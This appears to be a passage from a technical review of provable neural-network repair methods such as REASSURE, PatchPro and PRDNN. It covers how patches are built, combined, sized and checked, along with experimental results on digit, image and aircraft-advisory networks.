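For these image sets, each patch is a single linear layer that takes the last hidden layer's output as its input. Only the output layer follows, and the sum of two linear layers is another linear layer, so each patch amounts to a replacement output layer that the indicator selects for one box. A single replacement for all the boxes would have to correct the errors in every box. When Chi and colleagues trained one such patch on CIFAR-10, it repaired only 8 to 18 per cent of the known examples, little better than guessing among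 ten classes.

With separate patches, PatchPro repaired all the known adversarial examples without reducing accuracy on clean test images. This held for VGG19 and ResNet18, at both radii, with 50 to 1,000 examples. The table compares methods for 200 examples and a radius of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, and CARE adjusts the units it identifies as responsible for the errors.

| Method | VGG19: repaired | VGG19: accuracy lost (points) | ResNet18: repaired | ResNet18: accuracy lost (points) |
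|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchPro | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| PRDNN | 100% | 50.2 | 100% | 12.2 |
| APRNN | 100% | 61.9 | 100% | 7.6 |
| TRADES | 93.5% | 11.5 | 100% | 15.9 |
| CARE | 2% | 0.2 | 0% | 0 |

The gap widens with more examples. With 1,000 examples at this radius, APRNN reduced VGG19's accuracy from 93.4 to 11.3 per cent, about the level of guessing. PRDNN produced no result with 500 or more examples.

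PatchPro does better in these results partly because the methods are given different tasks. PatchPro's indicator picks a patch for each image, while the other methods have to fit all the corrections into one network without an indicator. The zero drawdown also follows from PatchPro's assignment rule, which gives a clean image only patches that favour the original prediction.

Larger patches, with three hidden layers of 200 units each, did no better. AutoAttack found failures in up to 2 per cent of the ResNet18 boxes that PatchPro had repaired with them. Chi and colleagues suggest this is because DeepPoly's bounds become looser as they pass through the additional ReLU units.

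On Tiny ImageNet, PatchPro again repaired all 500 or 1,000 examples with no drawdown. TRADES also repaired all of them, but it lowered the accuracy of WRN101-2, a wide residual network, by 43 to 52 points and that of ResNet152 to less than 6 per cent. CARE repaired none. As on CIFAR-10, PatchPro's accuracy on test images under attack equals the networks' accuracy on clean images, so the results on these larger networks are not further evidence that the patches generalize.

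### What a sound enclosure would cost

Interval arithmetic gives a crude enclosure of the features with about as much computation as running the network twice. It passes a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network. These limits always hold, but they ignore how the units' values depend on each other. In the running example, z₁ and z₂ each range from −1 to 2 on the unit square, so both features range from 0 to 2. The enclosure includes the features (2, 2), which no input produces because z₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and z₂ only at (1, 0). The output at (2, 2) would be 4, so a patch that satisfies the specification on the entire enclosure has to change some output by 2, although the real inputs require a change of only 1.

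For a box with a single correct label, even this crude enclosure is enough for a proof, because a large enough constant patch gives the correct label on any bounded set of features. PatchPro could therefore have kept its guarantee on large networks by using constant patches. A tight enclosure matters when the correction should be small, or when the outputs have both lower and upper limits.

Tight enclosures require a lot of computation because the bounds have to pass through all the convolutional layers, which the move to an inner layer was supposed to avoid. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation for such bounds grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of units per layer. It puts the practical limit for verifiers of this type at about 100,000 units, well below the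 650,000 in the modified AlexNet.

Their own repair method, ProRepair, also works with boxes in feature space, but these boxes serve a different purpose. The preimage of the correct outputs is the set of all features that f₂ maps to an acceptable output. ProRepair looks for a small box inside this set:

1. Centre a box of radius r on the features of the failing input.
2. Compute linear bounds for f₂ on the box. If they prove that every point in it gives an acceptable output, stop.
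3. Otherwise, move the centre to the corner of the box where the bounds predict the smallest violation, and repeat from step 2.

In the running example, the failing input (0.9, 0.9) has features (1.7, 0.9). With r = 0.1, the largest output in the first box is 2.8. Each move lowers both coordinates of the centre by 0.1, so after four moves the centre is (1.3, 0.5) and no output in the box exceeds 2.

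ProRepair then trains the weights of f₁ until the failing input's features fall inside the box. It does not change f₂ or add a patch. Training moves the features toward the centre of the box rather than the nearest face, because the distance to that face shrinks to zero at the surface and the training signal would vanish before the features were inside.

The box is thus a target for the features and doesn't necessarily enclose them. All features in the box lead to acceptable outputs, but a proof must also show that every input in the pixel box has features in that target, which would again require bounds on f₁. When Ma and colleagues repair a whole region, they obtain the proof by bounding the entire network on the input box and splitting the box until every piece passes, up to a limit of 10,000 pieces. The preimage guides the repair but doesn't reduce the computation needed to enclose the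 features.

### Patches without proofs

Other researchers placed patches at inner layers without seeking a guarantee. *PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for deployed networks whose inputs contain unfamiliar noise, such as fog or blur. The original network stays frozen. A small trained gate takes the features from several stages, predicts whether the input will cause an error, and picks the stage most likely to be at fault. A patch then adds its output to that stage's features. An automated search chooses the patch's architecture using unlabelled images from the new environment.

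Fang and colleagues tested the repair on held-out noisy images that the original networks had misclassified. With one type of noise at a time, the patched networks correctly classified on average 34 to 37 per cent of these images for three CIFAR-10 networks and 23 per cent for a Tiny ImageNet network. The best competing methods averaged 31 to 32 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 21 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. The gate was fairly reliable, ranking a failing image as riskier than a correctly classified one more than 90 per cent of the time for most types of noise, and about 80 per cent in the worst case. Its mistakes still matter because a missed failure gets no patch and a false alarm alters a correct output.

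*DeepPatch* (2023), by Wei, Wang and colleagues, defends against adversarial examples in a similar way. It adds units to a convolutional network and chooses between the original features and replacements for each image. Like PatchNAS, it relies on tests to show that it preserves accuracy on ordinary images.

### Cutting off an error with a half-space

The mathematicians Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin studied a much simpler device, which they call a corrector. It tests whether a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold and, if so, replaces the network's output. It therefore acts on inputs whose features lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space is defined by a single inequality, while a polytope enclosing an error can require hundreds.

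It might seem that such a large set would contain many inputs that the network handles correctly. In *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017), Gorban and Tyukin prove that in high dimensions it usually contains none. Their simplest case assumes that the features of the error, y, and those of M correct cases are independent random points, spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Choose a number r between 0 and 1. The corrector responds to every point that lies further than r from the centre, measured along the direction of y. It separates y from all the correct cases with probability at least

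1 − rⁿ − (M/2)(1 − r²)^(n/2).

The proof takes three steps:

- The corrector misses y only if y lies within r of the centre. A ball of radius r has rⁿ times the volume of the whole ball, so this has probability rⁿ.
- The half-space cuts a cap off the ball. The cap fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius √(1 − r²), so a given correct case falls in it with probability at most (1 − r²)^(n/2)/2.
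- The probability that at least one of the M cases falls in the cap is at most M times as large.

With 100 features, a million correct cases and r = 0.6, the probability of failure is at most about 1 in 10,000. With ten features and the same number of cases, even the best choice of r guarantees only a 14 per cent chance of success. The result depends on high dimension because, as the number of features grows, a ball's volume concentrates near its surface and the share inside a cap of fixed height shrinks towards zero.

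Real features are correlated and clustered rather than spread evenly through a ball, so their effective dimension may be much smaller than the number of units. Practical versions first keep the main directions of variation and rescale them to equal spread. The theorem extends to other distributions if they don't concentrate too much probability in small volumes. It also requires the error to be independent of the correct cases, so it doesn't cover an attacker who looks for correct images that trigger the corrector. A half-space also can't separate an error from a correct case with the same features.

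REASSURE needs no such assumptions about the data to guarantee that its patch is zero outside one polytope and a thin shell around it. A corrector also leaves everything outside its half-space unchanged, and an engineer can check it against any stored set of correct cases by computing one weighted sum per case. The theorem also gives an estimate of how many future inputs the repair will affect. REASSURE's proof does not, because it describes the shape of the patched region and not how often inputs fall in it.

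In the AlexNet experiment, the patches changed the predictions of at least 1.8 per cent of the validation images, even with 512 features and only 20 repaired points. High dimension alone did not keep ordinary images out of the patched regions, which is why the estimate matters. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because a linear region can be much larger than a cap.

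## Joining many patches, and how the model grows

A single patch applies its full correction everywhere in its region, including the border. If two patched regions touch, both corrections apply in full on their shared border, and their sum may be wrong there even though each is right by itself.

### Why a plain sum fails

One example is a network with one input between 0 and 3 and one output that must stay between 1 and 2. It has three linear regions: A₁ from 0 to 1, A₂ from 1 to 2, and A₃ from 2 to 3. The output rises from 2.5 to 3 on A₁, stays at 3 on A₂ and falls back to 2.5 on A₃, so it violates the limit on all three regions.

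Suppose the corrections are the constants p₁ = −1, p₂ = −2 and p₃ = −1, each applied on its own region. A correction of −1 would also be enough for A₂, but the larger value makes the effect easier to see. If three separate patches apply these corrections, two of them act at input 1 and together lower the output by 3, from 3 to 0. A larger slope parameter γ makes the overlap narrower, but the total correction at the border is still −3.

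Fu and Li avoid this by correcting the whole union first and then adding differences:

1. Apply p₁ on all three regions.
2. Add p₂ − p₁ = −1 on A₂ and A₃.
3. Add p₃ − p₂ = 1 on A₃.

The table shows the result for γ = 10.

| Input | Original output | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Output after the steps | Output after a plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
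| 0.95 | 2.975 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.475 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.75 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

At input 1 the steps add up to −2, which is A₂'s correction. At input 2 they add up to −1, which is A₃'s.

With L regions, step l adds the difference pₗ − pₗ₋₁, where p₀ = 0. Its support is

Sₗ = max(gₗ, gₗ₊₁, …, g_L),

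which equals 1 on region Aₗ and all later ones. Consider an input in Aⱼ that is outside every later region and its transition layer. There the first j supports are 1 and the others are 0, so the correction is

p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁) = pⱼ.

Each difference passes through two ReLU units per output, as with a single patch, and has its own constant Kₗ. ReLU units can also compute the maximum, because max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). For 87 regions, a running maximum starting from the last region takes 86 comparisons. Each depends on the one before, so the network becomes 86 layers deeper. Comparing supports in pairs adds only seven layers but requires more units.

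Regions that do not touch can have separate patches, as long as their transition layers stay apart. If V₁ and V₂ are the total violations of the two regions' inequalities, a linear program can find the smallest t for which some input has both V₁ ≤ t and V₂ ≤ t. Any γ of at least 1/t keeps the layers apart. The chain of differences is therefore needed only within a cluster of touching regions.

### The order of the patches

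Where two regions touch, the transition between their corrections has to lie inside one of them. Fu and Li's construction puts it in the earlier region, where the correction changes from that region's to the later region's. For a single output with fixed limits, this does no harm if γ is large enough, for the same reason that correct neighbours stay correct. With several outputs, whether the repair works can depend on the order of the regions.

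Let f(x) = (3 + 12 max(0, x), 0) for x between −1 and 1, and require y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 0. Both linear regions violate this. Call them Left, where x ≤ 0, and Right, where x ≥ 0. Two optimal corrections are

p_Left = (−1, −1) and p_Right = (3 − 8x, −3 − 2x).

Each makes y₁ + 2y₂ exactly zero throughout its region. If Left comes first in the chain, the next step adds

p_Right − p_Left = (4 − 8x, −2 − 2x).

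This is the same function that broke a correct neighbour in the counterexample to the neighbour theorem. Its two entries again shrink to zero at different points, and y₁ + 2y₂ reaches about 2 just left of zero, however large γ is. This time the violation is inside a region that the first step had repaired.

With Right first, the transition lies to the right of zero and the difference has the opposite sign. Then y₁ + 2y₂ is at most zero for every γ ≥ 1, so the repair succeeds.

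Fu and Li state as a corollary that a patch for a new region never makes an earlier patched region incorrect. They derive it from the neighbour theorem, so it holds only where that theorem does. A single patch always repairs its own region. In a chain of patches, this guarantee covers all of the last region, but it covers each earlier region only outside the transition layers of later ones.

Order also matters when touching regions have different specifications. In the three-interval example, suppose the output on A₂ must be at most 1, while A₁ and A₃ still allow up to 2. The steps above give an output of 2 at the border between A₂ and A₃, which is too high for A₂. Patching the regions in the order A₁, A₃, A₂ gives an output of 1 at both ends of A₂, which satisfies all three specifications. So a region with stricter limits than its neighbours should be patched last.

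If two touching regions must belong to different classes, no order works unless the two classes tie along the border. Tao and colleagues list such borders among the cases where REASSURE is unsound. They found another case, in which two failing points in the same linear region have conflicting requirements. REASSURE repairs a point by repairing its whole region, so the region would have to meet both requirements everywhere. The program does not detect this conflict and returns an incorrect network.

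### Adding a patch later

Suppose a new failing region B is found next to regions that already have patches. Adding B's patch at the end of the chain means extending every earlier support to cover B. It also puts B's transition layer inside the old regions, where it may undo their repairs.

Adding B at the front avoids both problems. The new chain applies p_B on B and all the old regions, then adds p₁ − p_B on the old regions, where it used to add p₁. On the old regions these two steps sum to p₁ and all later steps are the same as before, so every output there is unchanged, for any γ and any number of outputs. B itself needs checking again, since it now contains parts of the old regions' transition layers. The transition layers that lie outside all the patched regions also need checking again.

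The inequalities for B should come from the original network, because a patch adds units and each unit introduces a new border. In the proof of the neighbour theorem, Fu and Li list the new borders that cut neighbouring regions into smaller ones: one for each inequality, where its pair of units switches off; one where the support reaches zero; and two for each output, where the correction reaches zero.

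A patch changes the network's function only near the patched region, but the plane on which a first-layer unit switches runs through the whole input space. The 87 HCAS patches average 3.28 inequalities per region, which gives about 285 such planes even with only one unit per inequality. In three dimensions, 285 planes can cut space into as many as 3.9 million cells, compared with an estimated 326,000 regions for the whole original network. A search that identifies regions by their active units would have to visit each cell separately, even though the network computes the same function as before on most of them.

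### Counting the parameters

Fu and Li give the size of a patch as proportional to the number of inputs times the number of inequalities. On HCAS they measured an average of 66 new parameters per region. The following formula reproduces that figure for n inputs, m inequalities and k outputs:

2(n + 1)(m + k) = 2 × 4 × (3.28 + 5) ≈ 66.

Each inequality and each output has two units, and each unit has n weights and a bias. Tao and colleagues count each pair only once because its two units can share their weights, and they keep every inequality. Their formula is (n + 1)(m + k) + 1, where m is the number of hidden units.

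The table compares one patch with the network it repairs. For the MNIST networks, which classify handwritten digits, the patch sizes come from Tao and colleagues' formula. The other two patch sizes are averages that Fu and Li reported.

| Network | Network parameters | Inequalities | Parameters in one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | about 3,000 | 3.28 on average | 66 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 100 | 89,610 | 200 | 164,851 |
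| MNIST, two hidden layers of 256 | 269,322 | 512 | 409,771 |
| MNIST, eight hidden layers of 100 | 150,210 | 800 | 635,851 |
| AlexNet, patch at an inner layer | about 60 million | up to 512 | about 500,000 |

For the image networks that take pixels as input, a single unpruned patch is larger than the network itself. Fu and Li repaired up to 100 points on the network with two layers of 256 units. If each of 100 points needs its own unpruned patch, the patches add 41 million parameters, about 150 times as many as the original network has.

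The AlexNet figure is almost certainly per region, since the formula gives 536,000 parameters for one region with 512 features, 512 later hidden units and ten outputs. Repairing 50 points could then add about 27 million parameters, nearly half the size of the network. Fu and Li put the inner-layer patch at 0.1 per cent of the size of a patch on the pixels, which implies that the pixel patch has about 500 million parameters. Even a patch of that size would have to leave out most of the inequalities, because including one for each of the 650,000 units, with 150,528 coefficients each, would take about 10¹¹ parameters.

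Patches add parameters in proportion to the number of regions. Fu and Li count PRDNN as doubling the network's size regardless of the number of regions, because it uses two copies of the network. By that count, patches on HCAS add more parameters than PRDNN beyond about 46 regions, and patches for all 87 regions add about 5,700. But Tao and colleagues point out that PRDNN can store just the original network and the one layer it changed. In Fu and Li's main HCAS comparison, that is the first layer, which has 100 parameters, fewer than two patches add. APRNN adds no parameters for any number of regions, because it only changes existing weights and biases.

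### The size and number of PatchPro's patches

PatchPro's patches are much smaller than REASSURE's on images because they don't store the inequalities of a linear region. On MNIST, Chi and colleagues used a single linear layer from 784 pixels to ten outputs as the patch, which has 7,850 parameters. The indicator also stores the 784 pixel values of each box's centre. A thousand boxes therefore require about 8.6 million numbers, compared with 410 million for a thousand unpruned REASSURE patches on the network with two layers of 256 units. For each ACAS Xu network, Chi and colleagues used one patch as large as the network, so the repair doubles the network's size.

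On CIFAR-10, a single-layer patch has 5,130 parameters if the last hidden layer has 512 units, and a patch with three hidden layers has about 185,000.

The extra parameters made the repair worse. The repaired ResNet18 classified between 60.0 and 87.2 per cent of the attacked test images correctly with large patches, compared with 88.3 per cent with small ones. VGG19 scored between 91.2 and 93.4 per cent with large patches and 93.4 per cent with small ones. Training time hardly changed. For 1,000 ResNet18 examples at the larger radius, it was 5,325 seconds with small patches and 5,941 with large ones.

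A single patch for all the boxes takes the least space, but it repaired few of the known examples and did even worse against new attacks, withstanding AutoAttack in only 1 to 8 per cent of the boxes. One linear layer cannot correct errors towards ten different classes without information about which class is right.

Using one patch for each class avoids this conflict. One PatchPro variant chooses a patch by predicted class, so the number of patches does not depend on the number of repaired examples. For MNIST, it needs ten patches of 7,850 parameters each, or 78,500 parameters in total. Another variant chooses by the two highest-scoring classes and needs up to 90 patches, or 706,500 parameters. Both variants still tend to pick the wrong patch for an adversarial example.

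SERAC (2022), an editor for language models, also leaves the original weights unchanged. It keeps corrected examples in a cache and trains additional networks to adjust the output when an input is related to a cached example. Only the cache has to grow with each correction, but SERAC provides no proof that any correction works.

### How long repairs take

REASSURE computes each region's correction separately, so the repair time is roughly proportional to the number of regions. Repair is fast for low-dimensional inputs. Fu and Li repaired all 87 HCAS regions in 2.5 seconds on a desktop processor, while PRDNN took 26 seconds, nearly all of it spent listing vertices.

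Image networks take much longer. Chi and colleagues measured REASSURE and PatchPro on three MNIST networks. These are the times in seconds at a radius of 0.05:

| Examples | Smaller network: REASSURE | Smaller network: PatchPro | Larger network: REASSURE | Larger network: PatchPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 381 | 14 | 1,808 | 15 |
| 200 | 1,487 | 61 | 7,399 | 51 |
| 500 | 3,812 | 237 | no result | 291 |
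| 1,000 | no result | 757 | no result | 1,033 |

REASSURE needs about 7.6 seconds per example on the smaller network and 37 on the larger one. At that rate, 500 examples on the larger network would take 18,500 seconds, beyond the experiment's limit of 10,000. A thousand examples on the smaller network would take about 7,600 seconds, within the limit, so memory probably ran out first. REASSURE also produced no result for 500 examples on the third network, a convolutional one, although at nine seconds per example they would take only 4,500 seconds.

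Repair time also depends on the network's depth and width. When Tao and colleagues repaired 100 foggy digits, REASSURE took 490 seconds on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and 15,356 seconds (over four hours) on one with eight hidden layers of 200. The number of inequalities per region rose by a factor of eight and the time by a factor of 31. On the same tasks, APRNN took 5 seconds for the smaller network and 372 seconds for the larger one.

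### How long the patched network takes to run

In REASSURE, the patches are part of the network, so every input passes through every support, even if the input is far from any patched region. PatchPro's indicator compares the input with the stored centres and then runs only the patches it selects. Each comparison can stop at the first pixel that differs by more than the radius.

Tao and colleagues timed repaired versions of the smallest MNIST network on a batch of 10,000 images. The original network and APRNN's repair each took 0.2 seconds, and PRDNN's took 0.35. A lookup table that stored the right answers for the repaired points took 0.26 seconds, regardless of the number of points. REASSURE's running time rose with each repaired point.

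In the most extreme test, repairing 500 regions enlarged a network from 150,210 to 318,075,710 parameters. Classifying one image then took a minute and 8 GB of graphics memory. The increase is exactly 500 times the 635,851 parameters listed for one patch in the table of patch sizes, so these patches still contained all their redundant inequalities.

Most of the minute probably comes from how the program organizes the work rather than from the number of parameters, since a graphics processor can carry out 318 million multiplications in a small fraction of a second. A program that followed the chain formula literally would compute the last support 500 times, once for each step, and would perform 125,250 support computations in total, while a program that keeps a running maximum would compute each support only once.

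An index can reduce the work further. For each patched region, linear programs can find the smallest box that contains the region and its transition layer. The patch then needs to run only if the input lies in that box. With three inputs, this check excludes most patches after a few comparisons, but with 784 it may exclude far fewer, because the box around a slanted polytope can be much larger than the polytope.

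The way a program stores a region also affects how long it takes to test whether an input is inside it. Tao and colleagues' lookup method for polytopes stores the vertices, so it has to solve a linear program for each test. Its running time grew quickly with the number of polytopes. They timed it on five-dimensional boxes, for which ten comparisons with the lower and upper limits would have been enough.

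### Reusing the network's own units

Most of a REASSURE patch consists of coefficients for the region's inequalities, but the original network already computes what they measure. For each hidden unit, a patch can store one bit that records whether the unit is active on A. The total violation can then be

V(x) = the sum of |z| over all hidden units whose state at x differs from their state on A.

This V is zero on A. Conversely, suppose V(x) = 0. Then every first-layer unit is either in its recorded state or exactly at z = 0, where both states give the same output, so the first layer's outputs match A's affine formulas. These outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the same argument applies to that layer and then to each later one. Therefore x satisfies all of A's inequalities.

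The rest of the patch is unchanged from the earlier version written with V, and the result is still a continuous ReLU network. In the running two-input example, both units must be active on A. At (0.47, 0.97), only z₂ = −0.03 has the wrong sign, so V = 0.03, as before.

On the MNIST network with two layers of 256 units, such a patch needs 512 bits and the 7,850 parameters of p, which makes it about a fiftieth the size of an unpruned patch. For the network with 500 patches, the additional parameters would fall from 318 million to 3.9 million, plus 400,000 bits. A classification repair that raises the right class's output by a constant and lowers all the others by the same amount is even smaller, because it needs only the class, the constant and the bits.

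These savings come from a derivation, and experiments would have to confirm them. This version also makes γ harder to choose. In a deep network, V now follows the bent borders of the later layers, so a linear program can no longer find the smallest value of V on a polytope that needs protection. Computing V at a set of stored test images is still easy.

The recorded states of all hidden units can also serve as the key to a hash table, which returns the right correction in one lookup, however many regions it contains. The lookup finds only the region that contains the input, so it cannot support a transition layer. Without one, the correction would switch on abruptly, as in PatchPro, and the repaired network would lose continuity.

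### Other ways to limit growth

Pruning unnecessary inequalities is the simplest way to shrink a patch that stores them, and it adds no computation when the network runs. On HCAS it removes 97 per cent of the inequalities. Image networks benefit less. In the network with eight layers of 100 units, every region has at least 100 facets, although the limits on pixel values may make some unnecessary. With exactly 100 facets, each patch would still have about 86,000 parameters, so 500 patches would have 43 million. Fu and Li note that pruning can be done after the repair.

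Moving the patches to an inner layer shortens each inequality, but the corrections are then no longer local in the input space. Fu and Li suggest this may be worthwhile when there are many points to repair.

Merging regions reduces the number of patches. If two consecutive regions in the chain have the same correction, the difference between the corrections is zero and that step disappears, although the supports still have to cover both regions. In the three-interval example, the order A₁, A₃, A₂ makes p₃ − p₁ zero and leaves two steps. If the union of the regions is convex, a single list of inequalities can replace their separate lists.

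The merged region can include inputs that were already correct, as long as the correction does not harm them. Fu and Li's HCAS specification requires "strong right" throughout a box, so the constant correction for classification can cover the whole box. One patch with the box's six inequalities needs 88 parameters, compared with about 5,700 for the 87 separate patches.

Merging saves space by applying the patch to a larger area than necessary, so the scores change throughout the box, even where the advisory was already right. The largest change is still as small as possible.

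When there are too many patches, the owner can train a new network of the original size to imitate the patched one. This requires inputs that represent the network's normal use, but not the original labels, because the patched network supplies the target outputs. The proof for the patched network does not apply to the new one, which has different weights and linear regions. Matching the patched network on the training inputs does not guarantee correct outputs for the inputs between them, so the owner has to verify the new network against the specification and repair any violations.

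## Checking a patched network, and what the tests have found

The theorems about REASSURE assume a large enough γ, a correct K and exact arithmetic. An engineer still has to check a real patch, because the program that produced it chose particular numbers and may not have met these assumptions.

| Check | Measure | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The property holds on the whole region and its transition layer | Largest violation, found by linear programming | A wrong correction, or one that shrinks unevenly |
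| 2. Outputs elsewhere are identical | Share of distant inputs where the patch is not zero | K or γ too small |
| 3. Neighbouring regions are still correct | Share of correct regions that become incorrect | Damage to inputs or properties that were fine |
| 4. Unseen errors nearby are fixed | Share of new failing inputs that the repair corrects | A patched region too small to be useful |
| 5. The running program agrees with exact arithmetic | Largest difference in any output | Rounding errors |

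The first check is to rerun the inputs that prompted the repair. This takes seconds and catches conflicts that the REASSURE program misses. Tao and colleagues give an example in which the inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5 lie in one linear region, and their outputs must be at most 0.4, at least 0.5 and at most 0.5, respectively. An affine function's value at 3 is the average of its values at 2.5 and 3.5, so it cannot exceed 0.45 if those two outputs are within their limits. No affine correction on that region can therefore meet all three requirements.

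Papers usually report the share of known failures that a repair fixes, which Fu and Li call efficacy and Chi and colleagues call the repair success rate. A score of 100 per cent does not prove that the property holds across the region. In the running example, the faulty correction −x₁/2 − x₂/2 scores 100 per cent because it lowers the output at the known failure (0.9, 0.9) from 2.6 to 1.7. It also lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) to −0.3, which only a search over the whole region finds.

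Random sampling is a poor substitute for such a search, especially in the transition layer. In the two-output counterexample to the neighbour theorem, violations fill about 1/(6γ) of the domain. With γ = 1,000, that is about one input in 6,000, so a sample of 1,000 random inputs would contain no violations about 85 per cent of the time.

Papers use three measures for the second check, and each can miss a change. Drawdown is the loss in accuracy, so a newly misclassified image cancels out a newly corrected one. Fidelity drawdown is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes. It needs no labels, but it misses changes in the scores that leave the top class the same. The norm difference is the average size of the change in the class probabilities, so it can be small even when a few inputs change a lot.

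REASSURE's patches allow a stricter test. Wherever the total violation V is at least 1/γ, the patch must be exactly zero, and if it isn't, K is probably too small. In the running example, K should be 1. With K = 0.3, the original formula adds 0.2 to the output at (0, 0), far outside the patched region. (The shorter formula written with V usually avoids this error, because the amount it subtracts keeps growing with the violation.)

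The third check has to cover every property the network should satisfy. ACAS Xu has ten such properties, and a patch that fixes one can make the network violate another, either inside the patched region or next to it.

For the fourth, new attacks should target the patched network. Attacks made against the original network are designed to find its errors, and the patch may have moved those errors to other inputs.

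The fifth check is easy to do with a program that calculates in fractions. Such a program gives the network's exact output because a ReLU network only adds, multiplies and compares, and every 32-bit number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two. The program is slow, but a few hundred inputs are enough if they include some deep inside each patched region, some on either side of its border and some far away. Test accuracy can't replace this check, since it barely changed when Murray made some robustness certificates false.

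### REASSURE on digits, watermarks and aircraft advisories

In each comparison below, the researchers who ran the tests had developed one of the competing methods, and their own method outperformed the others on most measures.

Fu and Li first repaired a handwritten-digit network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They repaired it on test images it had misclassified, then measured its accuracy on the same test set. The original network scored 98.0 per cent. The second column of the table shows what the accuracy would be if only the repaired images' classifications changed.

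| Images repaired | Repaired images only | REASSURE | Retraining | PRDNN | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 67.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 81.9% |

The test set has 10,000 images, so repairing 100 of them raises accuracy by exactly one percentage point. REASSURE's accuracy matches the second column in every row, so it made no net gain on test images other than those it was given to repair.

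The overlap also inflates PRDNN's score. Its 96.1 per cent accuracy includes the 100 repaired images, so a net loss of 190 correct answers means it lost about 290 among the other 9,900. Retraining did slightly better than REASSURE when repairing 20 and 50 images, gaining about 20 correct answers on other images.

Fu and Li also measured the largest change in any class probability for each image, and averaged it over the 70,000 training and test images. With 100 repairs, the average was 0.0011 for REASSURE and 0.0916 for PRDNN. No probability can change by more than 1, so the 100 repaired images could contribute at most about 0.0014 to the average. REASSURE's average is below that limit, so we can't tell from it whether the patches affected any other image. PRDNN's average is more than 60 times that limit, so nearly all of the change must have come from the other images.

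The average change at random points near the repaired images was 0.25 for REASSURE and 0.51 for PRDNN. Fu and Li treat the smaller change as an advantage. But a patch that missed many of the nearby points would also produce a small average, while leaving errors at those points uncorrected.

The second test was to remove a watermark from a network. An owner can watermark a network by training it to give chosen labels to a set of randomly chosen images, and the repair had to change those labels without reducing accuracy on digits. The competing method, by Goldberger and colleagues, uses a verification program to find the smallest change to the output layer's weights that achieves the repair. Fu and Li could not run its code, so they tested repaired networks that Goldberger and colleagues had published.

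Both methods removed every watermark. REASSURE kept the original accuracy of 96.8 per cent whether it changed one label or 100. Minimal weight modification reduced accuracy to 87.5 per cent with one label, 57.1 per cent with five and 5.1 per cent with 100, which is worse than guessing among ten digits. Although it makes the smallest change to the weights, it changed the output probabilities over the digit images by an average of 0.955, close to the largest possible change.

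The third test used the HCAS network with 87 violating regions. Accuracy was measured on training data because no separate test data exist. The original network scored 97.9 per cent. The table also shows the average change at random inputs in the box that the specification covers. The last column gives the share of 79 correct regions that PRDNN made incorrect; REASSURE made none of them incorrect.

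| Regions repaired | REASSURE: accuracy | PRDNN: accuracy | REASSURE: change in the box | PRDNN: change in the box | PRDNN: regions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% | 0.000 | 0.316 | 4% |
| 20 | 98.1% | 83.1% | 0.022 | 0.372 | 8% |
| 50 | 98.1% | 83.8% | 0.176 | 0.384 | 8% |
| 87 | 97.8% | 85.6% | 0.459 | 0.466 | 0% |

These PRDNN figures are for changes to the first layer. Changing the last layer did more damage, breaking 66 per cent of the correct regions and leaving accuracy at 70.5 per cent.

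REASSURE has a clear advantage in accuracy, but its result on broken regions is weaker evidence than it seems. The 79 regions come from the mirror-image specification, under which the network should advise "strong left" when the intruder approaches from the right. The input boxes of the two specifications are half a turn apart in heading. The test therefore shows that the patches did not break distant regions, but it provides little evidence about regions that border a patch, where the neighbour theorem can fail. PRDNN also broke none of the 79 after repairing all 87 regions.

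The output changes in the box also show how much linear regions differ in size. Patches on the first ten of the 87 violating regions (11 per cent) changed the outputs by an average of only 0.00001, so those regions cover almost none of the box, and repairing them left the network almost as faulty as before. Patches on all 87 changed the outputs by an average of 0.459, so the outputs changed for at least 46 per cent of the sampled inputs.

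REASSURE's accuracy with 87 regions is slightly below the original network's. This may be because the training labels conflict with the specification at some inputs, where enforcing the specification would count as an error. Fu and Li do not say whether this happened.

### Why a repaired digit is still easy to attack

Chi and colleagues ran REASSURE on three digit networks to compare it with PatchPro. Each task started from known adversarial examples, one in each box to be protected. REASSURE corrected all of these examples in every run that finished, without lowering accuracy on ordinary test images.

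They then collected ten other adversarial examples from each box. The table shows how many of these the repaired networks classified correctly after 50 repairs.

| Network | Radius | REASSURE | PRDNN | APRNN | PatchPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 0.05 | 10.8% | 44.4% | 47.2% | 100% |
| small | 0.1 | 2.4% | 24.2% | 32.0% | 100% |
| small | 0.3 | 0.8% | 24.2% | 37.4% | 100% |
| large | 0.05 | 8.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% | 100% |
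| large | 0.3 | 2.8% | 42.2% | 20.4% | 100% |
| convolutional | 0.05 | 47.2% | 69.6% | 67.6% | 100% |
| convolutional | 0.3 | 4.0% | 44.8% | 70.0% | 100% |

PatchPro scores 100 per cent because its indicator applies the patch throughout the box. REASSURE applies its patch only in the linear region that contains the known example, so the patch applies to a second adversarial example only if that example puts every hidden unit in the same state as the known one.

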